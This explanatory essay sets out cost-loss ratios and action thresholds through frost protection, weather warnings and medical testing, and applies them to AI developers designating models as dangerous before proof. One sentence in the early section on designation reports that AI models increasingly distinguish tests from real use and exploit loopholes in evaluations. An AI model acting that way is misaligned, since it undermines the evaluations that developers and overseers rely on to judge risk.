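# Falling action thresholds when protective measures are cheap

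## Why does cheaper protection lower the probability that justifies acting?

An action threshold is the probability of danger above which taking a protective measure costs less, on average, than going without it. A gardener who hears in the evening that frost is possible overnight can spend an hour covering her rose bushes with cloth, or she can risk losing them. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a course that covers probability forecasting, uses this choice to explain the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protecting the bushes divided by the loss if they die. When the ratio is small, even a small chance of frost justifies covering them. Meteorologists have used the idea since the 1950s, and doctors use a version of it for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. The same arithmetic is also relevant to a newer decision, whether to designate an AI model as dangerous.

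### Designation before proof

Designating a model means deciding to treat it as having a dangerous capability, which triggers predefined safeguards. These are measures that reduce misuse or theft of the model, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests, monitoring, or limits on access.

Developers tie these decisions to capability thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the risk under existing safeguards rises meaningfully and the safeguards need upgrading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this definition and several of the thresholds, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes two levels in *Updating our Preparedness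 Framework*. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. A model at High must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, designates the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level.

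Such a decision usually has to be made before there is proof. A developer can test whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but the risk depends on whether the model lets someone do harm they could not do without it, and only the harm itself would prove that conclusively. Policymakers face a similar difficulty, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Testing before release has also become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards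 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether that was sensible depends on how probable harm must be to justify acting, and the cost-loss ratio gives that threshold.

### The expense table

The cost, C, is everything the decision-maker gives up by taking the protective measure, and she bears it whether or not the danger is real. For the gardener, it is the cloth and the hour. For an AI developer, it includes the legitimate requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. The loss, L, is the expected harm if the danger is real and nobody acts. L is an average because the harm can vary. A frost may kill all the roses or half of them, and someone who wants to use a model's dangerous capability may or may not get access to it. The probability that the danger is real is p.

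Two kinds of error are possible. A false alarm is protection taken when the danger was not real, as when the gardener covers her roses on a night that stays mild, or a developer designates a model that lacks the capability. A miss is a failure to protect when the danger was real. CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, sets out the expenses in a two-by-two table, which in the present terms looks like this:

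| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C (false alarm) |
| Do not protect | L (miss) | 0 |

Both entries in the top row are the same because the gardener uses her cloth and her hour before she knows whether the night will be mild. We also assume, for now, that covered roses always survive.

The threshold follows in three steps. If she protects, her expected expense is the average of the top row, weighted by the probability of each column:

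p × C + (1 − p) × C = C

If she does not protect, it is the weighted average of the bottom row:

p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

Protecting is cheaper when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

protect when p > C/L, so that p* = C/L

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the result to Thompson and Brier (1955). Carter adds that one should not protect when the probability is below the ratio, and that either choice will do when the two are equal.

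Suppose covering the roses costs $10 an evening and losing them to frost costs $200. The threshold is then 10/200, or 5 per cent. If the chance of frost is 10 per cent on each of a hundred evenings, frost should come about ten times. Covering the roses every evening costs $1,000, and never covering them costs about $2,000. If the chance is 3 per cent, covering them still costs $1,000, but never covering them costs only about $600, so the gardener does better to leave them uncovered.

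A cheaper measure has a lower threshold because it needs to prevent less expected loss to pay for itself. With the same $200 at stake, each percentage point of frost probability adds $2 of expected loss, so a $10 cover breaks even at a 5% chance of frost and a $5 cover at 2.5%.

One can also reach the threshold by weighing the two errors against each other. A false alarm wastes $10. A miss costs $190 more than covering the roses would have done, since the gardener loses $200 and has saved $10. One miss therefore weighs as much as nineteen false alarms, and she breaks even when frost is a one-in-twenty chance, which is 5 per cent again. (Doctors generally write the formula in this way, with the harm of treating a healthy patient set against the benefit of treating a sick one.)

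Carter observes that nobody needs a forecast when C/L is 0, because protection is free, or when C/L is 1, because protection costs as much as the loss. If the ratio is above 1, the cover would not be worth its cost even if frost were certain.

Some forecasters issue only yes-or-no predictions, and predict bad weather when its probability exceeds 0.5. Carter points out that they are in effect assuming a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 for everyone who relies on them. The gardener's threshold is 0.05. Someone who wants a developer to show that a model is more likely than not dangerous before adding safeguards also assumes a ratio of 0.5, meaning that the safeguards cost half as much as the harm they would prevent. That may be true of some safeguards, but it is a claim about costs and losses that needs its own argument.

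### Protection that works only in part

Cloth does not save every rose from frost, and no AI safeguard stops all misuse. *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023), a study of river-flow forecasts in Australia, splits the loss into a part that action can avoid and a part that it cannot. Only the avoidable part belongs in the ratio. If the measure's effectiveness, e, is the share of the loss L that it averts, the avoidable part is eL and the remainder is (1 − e)L.

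One entry in the expense table changes. When the gardener protects and frost comes, she now pays C and also loses (1 − e)L worth of roses. Her expected expense from protecting becomes:

C + p(1 − e)L

Her expected expense from not protecting is still pL. Protecting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and so:

p* = C/(eL)

With complete protection e is 1 and the formula reduces to C/L. Otherwise the threshold moves in proportion to the cost and in inverse proportion to both the loss and the effectiveness, as the gardener's figures show:

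| Measure | C | L | e | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth cover | $10 | $200 | 1 | 5% |
| Cloth at half the cost | $5 | $200 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Cloth over roses worth twice as much | $10 | $400 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Cloth that saves half the roses | $10 | $200 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A sheet of newspaper | $2 | $200 | 0.02 | 50% |

The newspaper is by far the cheapest measure in the table, but it also has by far the highest threshold. It averts 2 per cent of a $200 loss, or $4, so a gardener should not pay $2 for it unless the chance of frost is at least 50 per cent. If it averted less than 1 per cent, the threshold would exceed 100 per cent and no forecast could justify the expense. A low price alone is therefore a poor reason to adopt a safeguard. If the people most likely to misuse a model can easily get round a classifier, its e is small, and the case for it may be weak however little it costs to run.

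### A rule about action

The rule compares the probability of danger with a threshold, and cheaper cloth lowers only the threshold. A gardener who covers her roses at a 10 per cent chance of frost still expects a mild night, and she will be right nine times in ten. A neighbour who sees the covers can infer only that she put the chance of frost above her threshold of 5 per cent. A mild night does not show that she chose wrongly, since she had to choose before it.

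This distinction is easy to lose with AI models, because a model's designation can be mistaken for a finding about the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for weapons of the kinds named above. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company said that it had not yet determined whether the model required these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the relevant capability threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached the level from one that it treated as if it had. Evidence can support or refute the claim that a model has reached the level, but the decision to treat it as if it had requires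 only that the probability exceed p*.

A company may also believe the danger is real when it designates a model. OpenAI at first said only that Astra might reach the Critical level. By the time it designated the model, it had gathered more evidence and said it believed Astra met the threshold. Both companies made designations, so one has to read their stated reasons to learn how probable each thought the danger was.

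### What the rule assumes

The derivation rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

This reasoning assumes the probability is known. Frost should follow about one in ten forecasts that give it a 10 per cent chance, and CAWCR cautions that decisions based on probability forecasts will not be optimal unless the forecasts are reliable in this sense. The event also needs a clear definition. Frost can be defined by a temperature, but most of Anthropic's capability thresholds have no numerical definition, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The probability that a model gives "significant" help must therefore depend partly on what the estimator counts as significant.

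The rule also assumes a single decision, made now, between two options. The gardener cannot wait for a better forecast at midnight or cover half the bushes. Real choices are often graded. Laugesen and colleagues give the example of flood warnings, which distinguish minor, moderate and major floods, and warn that a two-option model may mislead for such decisions. A developer choosing among several strengths of safeguard is arguably in the same position.

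Costs and losses must be measured in the same unit for their ratio to be meaningful. That unit need not be money, since the cost is sometimes merely personal or emotional, according to the University of Utah course. If the gardener's grandmother planted the roses, their nursery price is the wrong figure for L, but the gardener still has to decide how many evenings of work they are worth to her.

Finally, the rule assumes that the decision-maker wants the lowest expected expense and has no further dislike of risk. Laugesen, in the supplement to the river-flow study, expresses this as a linear utility function, under which a loss of $200 counts exactly twenty times as much as a loss of $10. Carter describes an operator with limited capital who protects more often than the rule requires, because a short run of bad losses would be hard to bear. Carter compared this cautious strategy with the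 one that has the lowest long-run expense, using forecasts of cloud height at Seattle from the winter of 1965–66 and a version of the problem with several grades of protection. By Carter's calculation, the cautious strategy cost 11.2 per cent of the losses that protection could have prevented, and the other cost 10.3 per cent.

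## How do forecasters turn costs and losses into a threshold?

The Swedish scientist Anders Ångström used the cost-loss ratio in two papers on forecasting, published in 1919 and 1922, decades before Thompson and Brier's work in the 1950s. *Anders Angstrom and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) summarises both papers. Ångström described each user of a forecast by the ratio of the cost of protection to the "risked value", which is what the user stands to lose without protection. He derived expressions for the economic value of a warning and argued that nobody could work out that value without estimating the potential users' costs and losses. Few meteorologists knew of these papers until shortly before 1994, which may be why later authors usually credit Thompson and Brier.

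Economists then asked how much money better information would save. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, developed ways to value forecasts of any quality, from a long-run average to a perfect prediction. They concluded that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them better, even with no gain in skill. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, combined forecast records with a survey of losses in farming and industry, and estimated that improved forecasting could save the United States $739 million a year. Of this, $322 million would come from telling users how uncertain each forecast was, and the rest from better science. These figures are rough because many of the survey answers were estimates and Thompson assumed that every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1 was equally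 common.

Allan Murphy connected the cost-loss model to the Brier score, which forecasters often use to grade themselves. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Murphy showed in 1966 that it also measures the total value of the forecasts to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, doubts that real users are spread so evenly. In the few studies he found, the ratio was 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. He therefore calculated the value of a forecast separately for each ratio.

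### A night of overtime

A snowfall forecast from December 2008 shows how low a real threshold can be. *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, Grumm's paper for an American Meteorological Society conference, describes an institution in central Pennsylvania that would have to close, at a cost of more than $1 million, if three to five inches of snow blocked its roads and car parks. Clearing the snow overnight would cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime. The ratio of cost to loss was therefore about 0.004, so preparing was worthwhile if the chance of heavy snow was above about 0.4 per cent.

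The forecast called for three to five inches, and about one inch fell. The forecaster felt he had failed, but Grumm, who worked for the US National Weather Service, thought the forecast had been good for this user. Grumm put the chance of more than three inches at about 40 per cent if all the precipitation was snow. At that probability, the expected loss from doing nothing was at least $400,000, a hundred times the cost of the overtime. Rain or ice was also possible, so the true chance was lower, but it would have had to be a hundred times lower to make the overtime a poor choice.

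The calculation assumes that the crews could have kept the institution open. If they had only an even chance of doing so, the threshold would have doubled to 0.8 per cent, but the decision would have been the same. A sharper forecast would not have changed the decision either, unless it could have brought the probability below 1 per cent.

That is hard to do with the tools Grumm describes. He used an ensemble, a set of weather model runs with slightly different starting conditions or model designs, and took the share of runs that produced the event as its probability. His ensemble had 21 runs, so the smallest nonzero probability it could give was about 5 per cent. A single run with heavy snow would put the probability well above the institution's threshold, but the absence of such runs would not prove that the probability was below it. Richardson found the same difficulty in an idealised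 study of ensemble size. For rare events, users with low cost-loss ratios kept benefiting as the ensemble grew, and several hundred runs could be worth having.

### What a forecast is worth

Most users have some idea of how often an event happens, even without a forecast. This long-run frequency is the base rate, o. Someone who knows only the base rate should either always protect, at an average expense of C, or never protect, at an average expense of oL, whichever is cheaper. Someone with perfect forecasts would protect only when the event was coming, at an average expense of oC.

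Relative value measures how far a real forecast takes the user from the first of these positions to the second:

V = (expense using the base rate − expense using the forecast) / (expense using the base rate − expense using a perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a relative value of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing has a value of 0. The value is negative if the user would have done better ignoring the forecast. In a case study of road maintenance in south-central Sweden, published by Tudor Rose, snowstorm forecasts saved the road authorities 9.6 million kronor in a typical year compared with relying on the base rate. Perfect forecasts would have saved 26.6 million, so the relative value was about 0.36.

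The value depends on the user as well as on the forecast. Suppose a forecast says only yes or no. Its hit rate, H, is the share of events that it predicts, and its false alarm rate, F, is the share of uneventful occasions on which it wrongly predicts one. (This differs from the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that prove false.) Writing r for C/L and substituting the expenses into the definition gives two expressions:

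if r is below o: V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − r)/r]

if r is above o: V = H − F × [(1 − o)/o] × [r/(1 − r)]

Without a forecast, a user whose ratio r is below the base rate o would always protect. The forecast can help her only by identifying nights when she can safely skip protection, and every event it misses costs her L − C. As r falls, each skipped night saves her less and each miss costs her relatively more, so V falls too. A user whose ratio is above the base rate would never protect without a forecast, so it helps him by identifying nights when he should. As r rises, he saves less from each hit and wastes more on each false alarm, so V falls again. V therefore peaks where r equals o, because always protecting and never protecting cost the same there, and both expressions for V reduce to H − F.

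The institution in Pennsylvania is near the bottom of this range. Suppose heavy snow falls on one winter night in twenty. Paying the overtime every night costs $4,000 a night, and a perfect forecast would cut this to an average of $200, so no forecast can save more than an average of $3,800 a night. A single miss would cancel the savings from 249 nights without overtime. An imperfect forecast is useful to the institution only if heavy snow falls after a forecast of none less than 0.4 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the institution should pay the overtime every night in the snow season and ignore the forecast.

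Thompson's records for Seattle allow a check of this on real forecasts. They cover 915 probability forecasts of rain or snow, made 36 hours ahead. Precipitation followed 309 of them, a base rate of 34 per cent. The table below uses his counts to give the average expense per forecast for five users who would each lose $100 if caught unprotected. The yes-or-no forecast predicts precipitation when its probability is at least 50 per cent. In the next column, each user takes protection when the probability reaches their own threshold.

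| C/L | Base rate only | Yes-or-no forecast | Own threshold | Perfect forecast | Relative value at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10.00 | $19.51 | $10.15 | $3.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | $20.00 | $21.86 | $16.81 | $6.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | $30.00 | $24.21 | $22.23 | $10.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | $33.77 | $28.91 | $28.91 | $16.89 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | $33.77 | $35.96 | $33.31 | $27.02 | 0.07 |

The forecasts are most valuable to users with cost-loss ratios near 0.34. A user with that ratio who takes protective action when the forecast probability is 30 per cent or more gets a hit rate of 69 per cent and a false alarm rate of 24 per cent, which gives a relative value of 0.45.

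The user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 does slightly worse by following the probabilities than by always protecting herself. On the 346 occasions when the forecast probability was below her threshold of 10 per cent, it rained or snowed 36 times, or 10.4 per cent of the time. The forecasters were only slightly overconfident, but their error was enough to outweigh the small gain she could expect from going unprotected.

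### Why a yes-or-no warning suits only some users

Thompson compared his probabilities with yes-or-no forecasts and found that users with very low or very high ratios gained most from the change. In the table, for example, the user with a ratio of 0.1 cuts her expense from $19.51 to $10.15, while the user with a ratio of 0.5 saves nothing because the yes-or-no forecast already uses his threshold. But the first user could have saved slightly more by ignoring both kinds of forecast and protecting every time. For users like her, much of the benefit Thompson attributed to probabilities comes from no longer following a forecast based on a threshold that doesn't suit them.

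Users with moderate ratios have more reason to want the probability. At a ratio of 0.2, the yes-or-no forecast is worse than no forecast, while the same forecast expressed as a probability captures 24 per cent of the possible saving. Both use the same information about the weather. But forecasters who say "no" whenever the probability is below 50 per cent hide the difference between 5 per cent and 45 per cent, which this user needs because her threshold is 20 per cent.

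Richardson found a similar pattern over a much larger area. He examined forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than a millimetre of precipitation in a day across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. With a single run of the ECMWF model, users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the value of perfect forecasts, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from the full ensemble were worth more at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users, provided that each user acted at their own threshold. If everyone had to act at the same probability, most of that wider benefit disappeared, whichever probability Richardson chose.

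Public warnings usually impose a single threshold. Grumm says the National Weather Service generally issues a snow watch when the chance is about 50 per cent and a warning at about 80 per cent. An institution with a threshold of 0.4 per cent would wait far too long if it relied on either. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, note that Britain's early warnings of severe weather used a threshold of 60 per cent. That seems too high by the cost-loss rule alone, but the public's reaction to false alarms might justify it.

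A forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing only probabilities, as Richardson recommends. Users then have to know their own cost-loss ratio, and Grumm thinks forecasters need some knowledge of it too. Many people deciding whether to move their car off a flood plain have never calculated this ratio, so a warning service has to make some assumption about costs and losses for them.

### Four levels of rain warning

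A service can also issue several levels of warning so that people take cheap precautions early and expensive ones only when the danger is more probable. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, uses green (no severe weather), yellow (be aware), amber (be prepared) and red (take action). In *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) designed a system that chooses among these levels by their expected losses. They compared its warnings with those of a tool that gives Met Office forecasters a first suggestion.

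The Met Office tool counts how many ensemble runs fall into each of four rainfall categories. It looks up a colour for each combination of likelihood and severity, then suggests the highest colour that applies. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, an earlier draft of the study by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, gives the rule as a formula. A red warning requires more than 60 per cent of the runs to produce rain in the top category. The rule does not specify the cost of a false alarm or a miss, so Economou and colleagues argue that one cannot tell whether it is the best rule for anybody.

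Their own system needs a loss for every combination of warning and weather. They built each one from the cost of the precautions that people take at that level and the damage that those precautions fail to prevent. For a typical member of the public, they proposed these figures, on a scale where the worst outcome is 100:

| Warning | Very low rain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
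| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The system multiplies each loss by the probability of that category of rain, adds up each row and issues the warning with the lowest total. Each step up the scale therefore has its own threshold, which is the extra cost of the step divided by the extra damage it prevents. Suppose only very low or high rain is possible. Moving from green to yellow costs 4 and prevents 52 of damage, so it is worthwhile when the chance of high rain is above 8 per cent. Moving from yellow to amber costs another 8 and prevents another 26, so the threshold is 31 per cent. Moving from amber to red costs another 13 and prevents another 22, so the threshold is 59 per cent.

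Economou and colleagues drew up another loss table for a forecaster, whose losses consist of embarrassment. A red warning followed by very low rain gives the forecaster a loss of 70, compared with 25 for the member of the public. In the same two-outcome example, the forecaster would stay at green until the chance of high rain reached 36 per cent. A forecaster who protects his own reputation will therefore under-warn people whose precautions are cheap. Economou and colleagues suggest that this can go unnoticed if nobody has written down what the users stand to lose.

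Economou and colleagues used rainfall totals for Devon, recorded every twelve hours over two winters, and matching forecasts from a 51-run ECMWF ensemble. The high category was anything above 30 millimetres. They used 324 observations from the winter of 2012–13 to estimate how often each category of rain followed each kind of forecast. They then issued warnings for 278 twelve-hour periods in the winter of 2013–14, updating the estimates as they went.

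The rule for the public produced a red warning whenever the most common forecast in the ensemble was above 20 millimetres. The rule for the forecaster never produced one, because even the wettest forecasts were too uncertain to risk a false warning. The Met Office tool behaved much like the forecaster's rule and produced one red warning all winter. Economou and colleagues conclude that the tool may not suit risk-averse people.

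The study did not show that this led to greater losses for such people. It calculated losses for its own system, using several sources of probability, but not for the Met Office tool's warnings. Correcting the ensemble's probabilities against past rainfall gave lower losses than using the raw shares of runs, which overstated the chance of the heaviest rain. The figures in the loss tables are also hypothetical, and the warnings were most sensitive to the ratio between the highest cost of protection and the highest loss, which the study set at 0.25. If thorough precautions cost much more than a quarter of the highest loss, fewer red warnings might be right for the public as well.

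## When do doctors treat before they are sure?

Some patients are allergic to the contrast agent required for the definitive test for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Many doctors say they would give such a patient anticoagulants, drugs that prevent further clotting, if the chance of an embolism were as low as 5 to 10 per cent, according to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The chapter also suggests that the threshold for giving antibiotics for pneumonia may be below 10 per cent. At least nine in ten patients treated at these thresholds do not have the disease. However, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is so toxic.

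Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for such thresholds in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. It uses two quantities. H is the harm of treating a healthy patient, meaning how much worse off she is than if the doctor had left her alone. B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning how much better off he is than he would have been untreated. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The threshold is the probability at which the two are equal:

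pB = (1 − p)H

p* = H/(H + B)

This is the cost-loss rule in another form. A healthy patient bears only the cost of treatment, so H = C. A sick patient avoids a loss of eL but also bears the cost of treatment, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, where they comment on the 1975 paper. His net benefit is therefore B = eL − C. Then H + B = eL, so the threshold H/(H + B) becomes C/(eL).

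For the gardener, H is $10 and B is $190, which gives the same 5 per cent as before. B has to be net of the cost of the cover. Using the full $200 instead would give $10 divided by $210, or 4.8 per cent, which is nearly right, but the error grows with the cost. If the cover cost $100, the true threshold would be 50 per cent, but using the full $200 would give 33 per cent.

The two formulas agree only when treatment is equally hard on sick and healthy patients. If it is harder on healthy patients, one has to estimate H and B separately and use the medical version. One can also infer the ratio of B to H from a doctor's behaviour. A doctor who starts anticoagulants once the chance of embolism reaches 5 per cent implicitly values the benefit to a sick patient at nineteen times the harm to a healthy one.

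Patients may weigh the harms differently from their doctors. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) calculate the treatment threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the product of the harm of the disease and the proportion of it that treatment prevents. This is C/(eL) in different notation. They then multiply the harm of treatment by a number for how much the patient minds it, so a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as an equally serious clot has twice the threshold for taking anticoagulants.

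Doctors have not used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the calculated thresholds and those doctors apply, which has made the calculated ones seem implausible. Gouvernet and colleagues add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities, and that doctors are reluctant to let costs influence treatment in case patients get less than the best care. Some later versions of the model allow for regret.

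### When a test is worth doing

A doctor can often order a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which replaces the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. If it is between the two, she should test, then treat only if the result is positive.

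Four rates describe how accurate the test is:

| Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of sick patients who test positive |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of sick patients who test negative, 1 − TPR |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of healthy patients who test positive |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of healthy patients who test negative, 1 − FPR |

About 70 per cent of patients with coronary artery disease have an abnormal exercise electrocardiogram, compared with about 15 per cent of patients without the disease, according to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*. R combines the cost of the test with any pain or danger to the patient, in the same units as H and B.

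Suppose the doctor would otherwise leave the patient untreated. Testing then helps by finding sick patients, but it also leads her to treat some healthy ones, and every patient bears the cost of the test. The expected gain is:

p × TPR × B − (1 − p) × FPR × H − R

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the testing threshold:

(FPR × H + R)/(FPR × H + TPR × B)

If she would otherwise treat the patient, testing helps by sparing healthy patients the treatment, but some sick patients will miss out on it. The expected gain is:

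(1 − p) × TNR × H − p × FNR × B − R

The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which this is zero:

(TNR × H − R)/(TNR × H + FNR × B)

The table applies the same test to two treatments. The test detects 80 per cent of sick patients, gives a false positive for 20 per cent of healthy ones, and costs 0.1. Both treatments prevent a loss of 100 when given to a sick patient, but one costs ten times as much as the other.

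| | H = 1, B = 99 | H = 0.1, B = 99.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold with no test | 1% | 0.1% |
| Testing threshold | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Test-treatment threshold | 3.4% | Below zero |
| Best policy | Test between 0.38% and 3.4%, treat above | Never test, treat above 0.1% |

With the more expensive treatment, the test is useful over a range of probabilities on both sides of 1 per cent, but with the cheaper one it is not useful at any probability. The cheaper treatment is already worthwhile at 0.1 per cent, which is below the testing threshold of 0.15 per cent, and its negative test-treatment threshold means that testing is worse than treating everyone at any probability.

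### Why cheap treatment can make testing pointless

An example with a thousand patients, 20 of them sick, shows why. Testing them all carries a total burden of 100 units. The test misses four of the sick patients, who each lose a benefit of about 100 units, and clears 784 of the 980 healthy ones. If treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, clearing those 784 avoids 784 units of harm, which is more than the roughly 400 units lost through missed cases plus the 100-unit burden of testing. If treatment does only 0.1 units of harm, clearing them avoids about 78 units, which is less than the burden of testing even before counting the benefit lost by the four untreated sick patients.

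Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give a formula that shows when this happens. A test, like a forecast, is most valuable when the probability equals the threshold for acting without it. In the present notation, the value at that point is:

p* × (TPR − FPR) × B − R

If this value is negative, the test isn't worth doing for any patient. The value is 0.01 × 0.6 × 99 − 0.1, or about 0.49, for the more expensive treatment and 0.001 × 0.6 × 99.9 − 0.1, or about −0.04, for the cheaper one.

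Since p*B equals (1 − p*)H at the threshold, the test's highest value is also (TPR − FPR) × (1 − p*) × H − R. When the threshold is low, 1 − p* is close to 1, so the test is worth doing only if its burden, R, is less than about (TPR − FPR) × H, which in the example is 60 per cent of the harm of treating a healthy patient. Even a perfect test is not worth doing if its burden is greater than the harm of the unnecessary treatment it could prevent. An AI developer can make the same comparison when deciding whether to study a model further before adding a safeguard. If the study is a greater burden than applying the safeguard to a harmless model, the chance of avoiding the safeguard cannot justify the study, though it may be useful for other reasons.

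A test can also be pointless when the disease is already very probable. A man whose chest pain is typical of angina has about a 90 per cent chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98 per cent and a normal one lowers it to 76 per cent. Most doctors would start drug treatment at well below 76 per cent, *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* observes, so the result would not change what they do. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a similar case among patients with HIV in Uganda. A negative tuberculosis test would lead a doctor to withhold treatment from one patient, but another is so likely to have tuberculosis before the test that the doctor would treat him anyway, so the test is useful only for the first patient.

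The probability of disease may depend on the season as well as the patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* compares the two thresholds with the probability of malaria in each age group and season in Burkina Faso. A rapid test is worth using only where that probability falls between the thresholds.

These results depend on H including everything relevant. If needless antibiotics make bacteria more resistant, that harm belongs in H even though other patients will bear it, and the threshold for prescribing a cheap course of pills may be higher than its price alone would imply. The model also assumes that the patient has either one particular illness or none, as Gouvernet and colleagues note. In practice, a doctor may respond to a negative test by looking for another illness, a benefit the formulas leave out.

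When a test gives a number, cheaper treatment also lowers the cutoff a doctor should use to call the result positive. A lower cutoff finds more sick patients but produces more false positives. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends lowering the cutoff until the increase in the true positive rate, divided by the increase in the false positive rate, falls to [(1 − p)/p] × (H/B). If 2 per cent of patients are sick, this ratio is about 0.5 for the more expensive treatment above and 0.05 for the cheaper one. For each percentage point added to the true positive rate, the doctor should therefore accept about two extra points of false positives with the more expensive treatment and about twenty with the cheaper one.

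### Comparing tests when people disagree about the threshold

Pauker and Kassirer's method takes the harm and benefit of treatment as given and shows which patients to test. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, starts from a given group of patients and shows for which treatment thresholds a test is useful. It scores each policy by its net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives/N) − (false positives/N) × p*/(1 − p*)

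Here N is the number of patients, a true positive is a sick patient whom the policy would treat, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it would treat. Each false positive is weighted by H/B, the harm of one unnecessary treatment as a fraction of the benefit of one necessary treatment. At the treatment threshold p*B = (1 − p*)H, so H/B = p*/(1 − p*). Someone with a threshold of 10 per cent would accept nine false positives to find one sick patient, so each false positive counts for a ninth of a true positive. At a threshold of 1 per cent, it counts for a ninety-ninth.

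The idea is much older than its use in medicine. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado predictions as the gains from correct predictions minus the losses from false ones. Vickers and Elkin cited Peirce, and their formula is essentially his with the benefit of a correct prediction set to 1.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick and the test again has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent. Treating everyone gives 100 true positives and 900 false positives. Treating only those who test positive gives 80 true positives and 180 false positives. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients, measured in true positives, at various thresholds. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

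| Threshold | Weight on a false positive | Treat everyone | Treat those who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | 91 | 78 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 53 | 71 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0 | 60 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −125 | 35 |
| 40% | 2/3 | −500 | −40 |

Testing is the best policy for thresholds between 2.7 and 30.8 per cent. Böttcher and Felder show that when a test is free and harmless, the lower limit is the share of patients with negative results who are sick (here 20 out of 740), and the upper limit is the same share among patients with positive results (here 80 out of 260). A person whose threshold is below the lower limit would want treatment even after a negative result, and a person whose threshold is above the upper limit would refuse it even after a positive one.

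This lets people compare policies without agreeing on a threshold. If everyone's threshold is between 5 and 20 per cent, they should all prefer the test. If some people have a threshold of 1 per cent and others 5 per cent, they disagree about the harm of unnecessary treatment, and better data on the test's accuracy may not settle that. The formula does not include the cost of the test, which one has to subtract separately.

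### What lowered the threshold for statins?

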